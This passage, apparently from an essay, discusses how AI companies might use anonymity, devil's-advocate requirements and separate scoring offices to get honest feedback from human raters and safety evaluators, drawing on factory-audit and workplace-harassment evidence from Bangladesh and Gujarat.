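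A company could get a similar effect by requiring every evaluator to write the best case against release. Evaluators who privately agree with the case could then make it without revealing that they agree, just as a worker in Bangladesh could blame the system for a "yes". Managers may get used to such objections and treat them all as an exercise, so the company could require a written answer to each one. It would also be better not to wait for a second evaluator to raise the same point. Among the Bangladeshi teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, only 8% had another who did, so a rule requiring two complaints would have missed most cases. Evaluators may be just as isolated when each tests a different danger.

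### Whether anonymity invites careless work

Managers can reasonably object that people take more care over work that carries their name. A rater whose labels nobody can trace has less reason to read a long response to the end, and an anonymous evaluator can settle a grudge or repeat a rumour. Anonymity could make feedback worse overall if it reduced deference slightly but made people much more careless.

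Auditors under the old system in Gujarat were formally accountable. They signed their reports, needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for a false reading, yet 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. In practice they answered to the factory, which was content with false readings. The auditors weren't anonymous under the new system either, but they became more accurate because the factory lost control over their pay and somebody else began to check their work. Accuracy seems to depend on who can trace a report to its author, and whether that person has a reason to want it true.

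A labelling company can apply this by replacing raters' names with code numbers. The reviewer sees only the labels and the numbers. A separate office keeps the list of who has which number, scores each rater on gold questions and expert checks, pays the bonuses and drops careless raters. Raters are then fully accountable for accuracy, but the reviewer can't punish them for their opinions. This costs a salary or two and fails if the office reveals who the raters are. Changing the code numbers every week would make it harder for a reviewer to recognise raters by their labelling habits.

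The reply is weaker for judgements that no expert can check, because the office then can't tell who was careless. It can ask for evidence of effort, such as notes on what the rater looked at, but raters can fake notes. The company may still gain from anonymity for these judgements, because averaging many reports removes most careless errors but not a shared bias. Even a single careless but honest report can be more useful than a deferential one, as with the earlier evaluator on a flat salary, though a tired evaluator with no fear of discovery might be so careless that the deferential report would be more useful.

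Anonymity also makes it harder to follow up on a safety report. If an anonymous evaluator writes that a model "gave some assistance" with a dangerous procedure, the manager will want to know how much, on which step and after how many attempts. The office that holds the key can relay the manager's questions and the evaluator's answers, but each exchange might take a day, and a detailed answer may identify the evaluator if only one person in the building ran that test.
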